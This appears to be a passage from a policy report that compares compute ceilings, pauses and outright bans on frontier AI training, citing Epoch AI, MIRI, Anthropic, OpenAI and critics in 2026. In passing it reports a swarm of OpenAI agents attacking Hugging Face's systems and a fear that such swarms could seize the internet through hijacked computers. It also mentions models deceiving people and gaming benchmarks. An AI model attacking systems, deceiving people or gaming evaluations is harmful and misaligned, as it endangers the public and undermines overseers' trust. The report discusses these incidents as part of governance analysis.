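Companies with less money have also kept fairly close to the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet by Epoch AI's measure, the best models with published parameters have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap might be wider without the leaders' models to imitate, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone's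 training runs stopped growing.

In February 2026, Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation. Gains later in 2026 are harder to interpret. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's newest models may owe some of their strength to larger runs. All these comparisons depend on benchmarks, and developers can train a model to score higher on them without improving its real work equally.

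### The overhang argument

Opponents of a pause often argue that while governments forbade new training, companies would continue to acquire chips and discover better methods. When the pause ended, companies would use all of these at once, and AI would improve suddenly instead of in steps that people could watch and adapt to. The unused potential that builds up during a pause is known as an overhang.

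The argument depends on chips accumulating during the pause. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace the largest possible run would be 19 times larger after two years. But most of this growth came from higher spending, and companies that could not train new models might buy fewer chips. If spending on each run stayed constant, the largest run would grow only about 1.7-fold over two years, because the computation a dollar buys rises about 1.3-fold a year. Actual growth would probably fall between these figures, because companies also buy chips to run their existing models and could later use many of those for training. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips in advance.

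Methods would also have to improve while nobody was using them in new models. A strict halt would make this difficult because it would rule out training experiments as well as finished models. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's 2025 list needed almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations. Researchers could continue that kind of work and keep collecting data. A looser pause would allow much more. The halt proposed in the 2023 open letter applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, so researchers could have developed methods on smaller models and saved them for larger ones.

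Developers would then have to combine the chips and methods quickly. A full jump in one step seems unlikely, because large runs take months and some methods that worked in small experiments would fail. But developers would also be using the methods that gain most from scale at full scale for the first time, so the result could be harder to predict than an ordinary new model. Governments could reduce the problem by raising the limit in stages. Four fivefold increases would take a ceiling from 1e24 to about 6e26 FLOP, slightly above today's largest known run, and developers could study the models at each stage before the next.

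The argument's last claim is that a sudden jump is worse than reaching the same level gradually. Without any limit, developers would have had the same chips and probably better methods by the end of the two years, so the jump would not normally take AI further than it would have gone anyway. The harm would come from having less experience with systems of intermediate strength. A supporter of the pause can reply that safety researchers would have had two more years to work. Whether that time makes up for the lost experience depends on how much they can learn from existing models. If they learn mostly by studying each new generation, a pause delays much of their work as well as the danger.

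The calculation below compares the overhang under the four rules after two years. It assumes the higher figure for chips, a threefold yearly improvement in methods wherever research can continue, and no limits beyond the main rule. A 19-fold increase in compute combined with a ninefold gain in methods is equivalent to about 170 times as much compute.

| Rule, in force for two years | Gain that the strongest models make meanwhile | Gain stored until the rule ends |
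|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 5e26 FLOP | About 9-fold, from methods | About 19-fold, from chips |
| Ceiling at 1e24 FLOP | None from new training | About 170-fold, from chips and methods |
| Halt to all new general-purpose training | None from new training | About 19-fold from chips, plus a little from methods |
| Halt to training-chip production | At least 9-fold, from methods, and more from larger runs on existing chips | Very little |

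On these assumptions, the overhang argument is strongest against a low ceiling that leaves research unrestricted. Researchers could improve their methods on small models for two years, but nobody could use those methods to build a model stronger than today's best until the ceiling was raised. A strict halt would create a smaller overhang because it would also slow research. A ceiling at the current frontier would let developers use better methods as they found them, so only chips would accumulate. If methods improved 60-fold a year, small models would pass today's frontier after about 18 months. That would release part of the overhang before the low ceiling ended, but the ceiling would by then have failed at its main purpose.

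If the MIRI draft's limits on research and chip production worked, neither methods nor chips would accumulate much. If only the research limits failed, methods would improve while the ceiling stayed in place, as in the second row.

The size of a jump also depends on who has prepared for it, as the Soviet Union's rapid return to nuclear testing in 1961 showed. A company or government that had prepared its chips, data and methods during an AI pause would have a similar advantage over one that had let its teams disperse. Each side would have a reason to prepare in case the other did, and those preparations would add to the overhang.

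## Does a ceiling win agreement by approving what lies beneath it?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law to slow the most advanced AI developers without stopping them, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, published a warning the same day that under such a law companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Several non-nuclear countries had made a similar charge against the 150-kiloton ceiling in 1974.

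Applied to any ceiling, the charge has three premises:

1. When governments forbid an activity above a certain size, people take the rest of it to be approved.
2. Approval brings the activity money, talent and respectability.
3. The extra activity below the line, together with weaker pressure for a ban, does more harm than the ceiling prevents.

Anyone who accepts all three should refuse the ceiling and hold out for a ban.

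### Approval below the line

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids a training run because of its size. A treaty that outlawed runs above 1e24 FLOP would therefore give developers no new freedom, just as the 1974 treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union no new freedom to test.

Still, an activity has more legitimacy if governments have examined it and left it alone than if they have never got round to regulating it. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders sought that legitimacy for models below a clear boundary, which companies and open-source projects could build without the kind of regulation the leaders proposed for superintelligence, according to The Decoder. They argued that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the systems that worried them. That is a fair point, but a government that adopted the boundary would also be telling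 the public that smaller models need no such attention.

A law can grant permission more directly. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, points out that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026. Common Dreams reports that the draft would override certain state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Such a law would make the first premise plainly true, because it would protect companies from authorities that could otherwise have stopped them.

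Legislators can also write the opposite into the text. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and that he does not want compliance to shield companies from liability. A court could then hold a developer responsible for harm from a model that met every legal limit. This is a stronger safeguard than a statement of good intentions, because an injured person can sue under a liability rule. The parties to the 1963 test ban declared in its preamble that they wanted to end all testing, but they kept testing for decades, and nobody could sue them over the preamble.

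Some of the strictest AI proposals require explicit approval. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would approve in writing every training run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an international agency to approve deployments and all new training runs above a certain size, perhaps one billion parameters. Westover and Sheffield's objection applies to these approvals, since they argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. An inspector's signature would reassure people more than the tests behind it justified. The objection has less force against a plain ceiling, because an inspector who only counts operations does not vouch for any particular model.

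### Money and respectability

AI companies do not need a treaty to attract money. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the AI industry with the industry restrained by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He put the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion and the value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is a year's sales and the second is a company's market value. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Bullock calls it a trillion-dollar company.

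A ceiling might still protect companies' existing funding. Investors dislike uncertainty about future rules, and with a settled limit, they would know which work is safe to fund. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its share sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei published his proposal, but one day's price after a volatile first week of trading does not show what investors thought of the plan.

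Better evidence would come from how developers respond to the compute thresholds governments have already set. If companies valued the lighter treatment below a threshold, many models should fall just under it. If they valued the prestige of being officially among the most advanced, some might aim just over it.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP in April 2025. Two exceeded 1e26, the line that the Biden administration set in its last days for export rules on AI. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European line by the end of 2028, but say this might be too high because rules could make companies less willing to release models above these lines. They don't claim that companies have already held back models for this reason.

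We cannot tell from those counts whether anyone aimed for either side of a line. The European duties began only in August 2025, after Kumar and Manning's count. Outside estimates are also too rough, since Epoch AI thought 22 models fell below 1e25 FLOP but could not be sure. A company that deliberately stopped at 9e24 FLOP would look much like one that used 1.1e25 without thinking about the law.

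The nuclear record is clearer, because American and Soviet testers did work close to 150 kilotons. But exceeding that limit broke a treaty, while a developer who crosses the European threshold takes on extra duties. A real compute ceiling would therefore probably attract more runs to its upper edge than a trigger threshold does. This is weak support for the second premise, however, because the ceiling's purpose is to make companies that would otherwise have trained larger models reduce their runs to the limit.

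### How much pressure would a ceiling cost?

The third premise compares things that nobody can measure, but simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose C is the good that a ceiling does and H is the harm from extra activity below it. B is the good that a ban would do, p is the chance of eventually getting a ban without the ceiling, and q is the chance of getting one with it. Accepting the ceiling is then a mistake if

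(p − q) × B + H > C

Leaving H aside, if a ban is worth five times as much as the ceiling, the ceiling must lower the chance of a ban by more than 20 percentage points to do more harm than good. Someone who thinks a ban had only a 10 percent chance to begin with cannot believe this, because the chance can fall by at most 10 points. If a ban is worth 50 times as much, a fall of just over 2 points is enough.

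This explains some of the disagreement. People who think a ceiling would merely postpone a catastrophe see very little value in it compared with a ban, so even a slight loss of pressure for a ban seems serious to them. People who expect more ordinary harms from AI think a ceiling would achieve much of what a ban would. MIRI's researchers fear the catastrophe and still propose a ceiling, but theirs is so low, and comes with so many limits on research, that leading developers would hardly take it as approval.

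How much a ceiling weakens pressure for a full ban depends on what alarms the public. Pressure for a full test ban faded after 1963 because the partial treaty had reduced the fallout that alarmed people. A limit on new training would not reduce alarm in the same way, because existing models would stay in use. The event that did most to change Amodei's mind in 2026 was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Existing models could cause similar incidents under a training ceiling, and people would continue to demand action.

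A ceiling could also leave behind inspectors and records that a ban would need. Scher wants inspectors to track AI chips, and at first they would look for large training runs and leave other uses alone. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, he says, governments would have to move the line. They would not need a new system for finding the chips. He thinks finding them is feasible partly because about three factories make the essential component for nearly all of them. He is much less confident about finding small data centers, and a ban would face that problem too.

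The 1974 ceiling left behind a less useful tool, since the cable that measured large explosions could not find small hidden ones. A register of chips would help with training runs of any size. The practice of giving outsiders access is developing more slowly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but that the companies are protecting their intellectual property and have not fully delivered it.

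### Why "none" is a clearer line than any number

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known argument for zero in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange a place beforehand, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Its main advantage was that each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

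Schelling thought that limits in war worked in a similar way. In the Second World War, the two sides could have adopted many rules about poison gas, such as using it only against soldiers or only in defense. "No gas" was the rule that each could expect the other to recognize without negotiating. He reasoned the same way about small nuclear weapons. Some do no more damage than a large load of ordinary bombs, but once an army has used one, no size stands out as the place to stop.

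AI ceilings are open to dispute over where to set the line. Campaigners and researchers have proposed 1e21, 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP, and a government that wanted 3e24 could fairly ask what was special about those numbers. Scher and colleagues chose a number partly to avoid disputes about words. A number does make it easier to decide whether someone has broken the rule, but it doesn't make it easier to agree on the rule.

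The 150-kiloton limit shows that an arbitrary number can last. Nobody recorded a calculation behind it, yet it stayed the same for the 14 years both countries tested under it. Schelling's strongest examples involved enemies who could not talk to each other, whereas treaty negotiators can write down any figure they like and return to it when they disagree.

A ban must also specify what it prohibits. A ban on all AI training would cover spam filters and weather forecasts, which almost no campaigner wants to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a narrower ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal regulations were in place. "No superintelligence" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but inspectors cannot detect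 superintelligence in advance. Scher argues for stopping early mainly because nobody knows where the dangerous point lies. Inspectors can count compute, but it has no natural stopping place above zero. The bill's pause on advanced development partly covers this gap, but somebody would have to define "advanced".

The simple line also has a moral advantage. Casar's slogan is "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and few people would demonstrate for a limit of 1e24 FLOP. Exemptions weaken this appeal. Some supporters of a compute cap would let one international project exceed it under tight security, but if the cap exists because nobody knows how to control such a system, the danger does not depend on who builds it. A government asked to give up a powerful technology because it might kill everyone will also wonder why the rule has an exception.

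A ban's moral force depends partly on what people already believe. Scher notes that people everywhere regard chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, while many do not yet see AI that way. A campaign for a ban may help change that, as the campaign against fallout changed how people saw nuclear tests. This is a reason to campaign for a ban even when the likely result is a ceiling.

### A ban that nobody signs

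One objection to a ban is that it restrains nobody if the countries that matter refuse to join. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, makes this case in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He thinks even a conditional slowdown, limited to the most capable systems and verified among the few countries and companies able to build them, would fail. Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, and Beijing would not pause while American firms were ahead.

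Amir's evidence is uneven. Within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, a Chinese manufacturer was making chips for Huawei's phones that the restrictions were meant to prevent. But China had not agreed to those restrictions, so its response is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit it had negotiated.

His other example is more useful. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by turning them off for everyone. A government can evidently stop a developer quickly. Anthropic also pointed out that the flaw behind the order could be reproduced in rival systems, so stopping one company did not remove the danger.

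Amir prefers rules that benefit each country whether or not its rivals follow them. His two examples are a requirement that a human authorize any use of lethal force and direct lines of communication for crises. A general has good reason to keep weapons from firing without orders whatever the enemy does. But neither rule would limit AI development, which is what supporters of ceilings and bans want.

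A ceiling low enough to restrain the leading developers requires nearly as much trust as a ban, because each country must still confirm that the other isn't hiding a large training run. Countries agree to ceilings more easily mainly because ceilings restrict less. In 1974, for example, the American weapons agencies opposed a threshold on nuclear test yields less strongly than they opposed a ban.

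Scher's view of superintelligence would reverse Amir's argument. According to Scher, a country that built a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goals would be destroyed along with everyone else. If governments believed this, they would refuse to build one even if a rival was trying, though they would still want to stop the rival. A ban would then be the sort of rule that Amir thinks can last. Its political prospects therefore depend a good deal on whether leaders come to see superintelligence as a weapon they could use or as a danger to themselves.

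### What companies accept

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called on governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Amodei used the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

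He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares learning about alignment from them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the objection that a pause deprives researchers of new systems to study, at least while they can still learn from existing ones.

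Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he considers several levels of international agreement possible. The easiest is a ban on clearly dangerous uses, followed by shared tests before release and a limit on how fast AI improves itself. The hardest is a broad slowdown or pause, which he thinks is unlikely soon because countries could not be sure others were complying.

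His November outline goes further but still permits continued development. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training, release or internal use. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. The law would stop models that pass certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety, rather than cap compute. Diario TI notes that he gives no figures for those levels. He regards stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and the benefits are large.

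OpenAI's position has changed since 2023, when its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. But it still wants to keep improving its models within limits that developers agree on.

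OpenAI also complains that it lost ground because of its September pause, and that it cannot know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. This is a good reason for common rules, but it does not favor a ceiling over a ban, because a halt that covered every developer would protect a cautious company from its rivals just as well. OpenAI's preference for limits that move has to rest on its other belief, that smarter AI is worth building.

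The two companies differ most over who should decide. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and Anthropic on legislation. Amodei thinks self-regulation is inadequate because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

Other companies have promised less. Sam Altman agreed in September that the frontier needed pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

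So far the restraint has been modest. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also released two new frontier models in November, and OpenAI kept releasing them after September, according to Actualno. Bullock thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. If Congress drafted a strong bill based on Amodei's essay, the company would have to publicly support or oppose it.

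### Objections from both sides

Campaigners for a pause think these limits are too high and too brief. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Many of these critics want a wait of years rather than 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers, even with AI to help them, are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. He concludes that a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement, because the United States is not many years ahead of China.

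Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and American diplomats would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause would depend on another country's response, as Eisenhower's 1958 offer did. Its supporters would accept some risk to send that signal, while Amodei expects a halt to give the other side an advantage.

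Mowshowitz wants Amodei to clarify his position. If Amodei rejects a pause only because China might continue, he should say that he would welcome an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would still object to that, China is not his decisive reason, and he needs to argue from the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

Even campaigners for a "pause" may allow some training. PauseAI would stop the training of general models that exceed 1e25 FLOP or 1e12 parameters, or that are expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities, unless developers can guarantee safety. Below those limits it would allow training under supervision. Its proposal is therefore a ceiling with a condition for lifting it. It differs from the companies' plans because its limit is far below current models and PauseAI accepts that the condition may never be met.

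Other doubters fear that pacing would do too much. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reviewed the July letter with several colleagues. They found evidence of rapid progress toward AI that does AI research by itself, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI in general or how dangerous it would be. They write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly.

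They would judge any measure by five tests. It should address only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and do little damage if the feared risks never appear. It should also not penalize the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that others could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few firms. A ceiling of 1e24 FLOP would fail the third test, because it would halt nearly all frontier training even if the danger proved imaginary. A ceiling above today's largest run would do better on that test but would stop very little at first.

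If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would define thresholds at which automated research becomes severely risky. Companies that crossed one would receive incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or wider use of existing models. The thresholds would trigger these incentives but forbid nothing outright. The group also worries that waiting could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centers after a public backlash. They support a modest rule now partly to avoid a bad ban later, which is exactly what is wrong with ceilings according to the legitimation argument.

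### What the public supports

PauseAI wrote in October 2024 that between 64 and 69 percent of Americans supported a pause. Those percentages cannot show how people would choose between a pause and a ceiling, because someone who favors a pause in a poll may want all training to stop or may only want to block models stronger than the ones they already use. PauseAI itself uses "pause" in the second sense.

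A more informative survey would describe a ceiling, a temporary halt and a permanent ban separately, explain which services each would affect, and ask people to rank them. It would also have to be recent, because the 2024 figures came before the agent attacks and resignations of 2026, which may have increased support, and before AI became as useful at work as it is now, which may have reduced it.

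### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But at the end of that month he signed the voluntary White House Accord, which he called "morally binding", according to Mint. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help the Sanders–Casar bill get a hearing, but Trump could still veto it.

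China's reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile too. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Both remarks, quoted here second hand, condemn an American plan, so we can't tell from them whether China would accept a limit it had helped to write. The two governments have at least agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

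The Chinese complaint makes more sense given the rest of Amodei's package. Along with limits on American developers, he wants stricter controls on chip exports and restrictions on China's remote use of data centers. The package would slow the United States and is meant to keep China from catching up.

A common ceiling without those controls would have the opposite effect. American companies would stop at the limit while Chinese companies could continue until they reached it. Schlesinger had a similar fear in 1974, that a test threshold would let the Soviet Union catch up on small warheads. Beijing would therefore have reason to like such a treaty, and Washington to refuse it.
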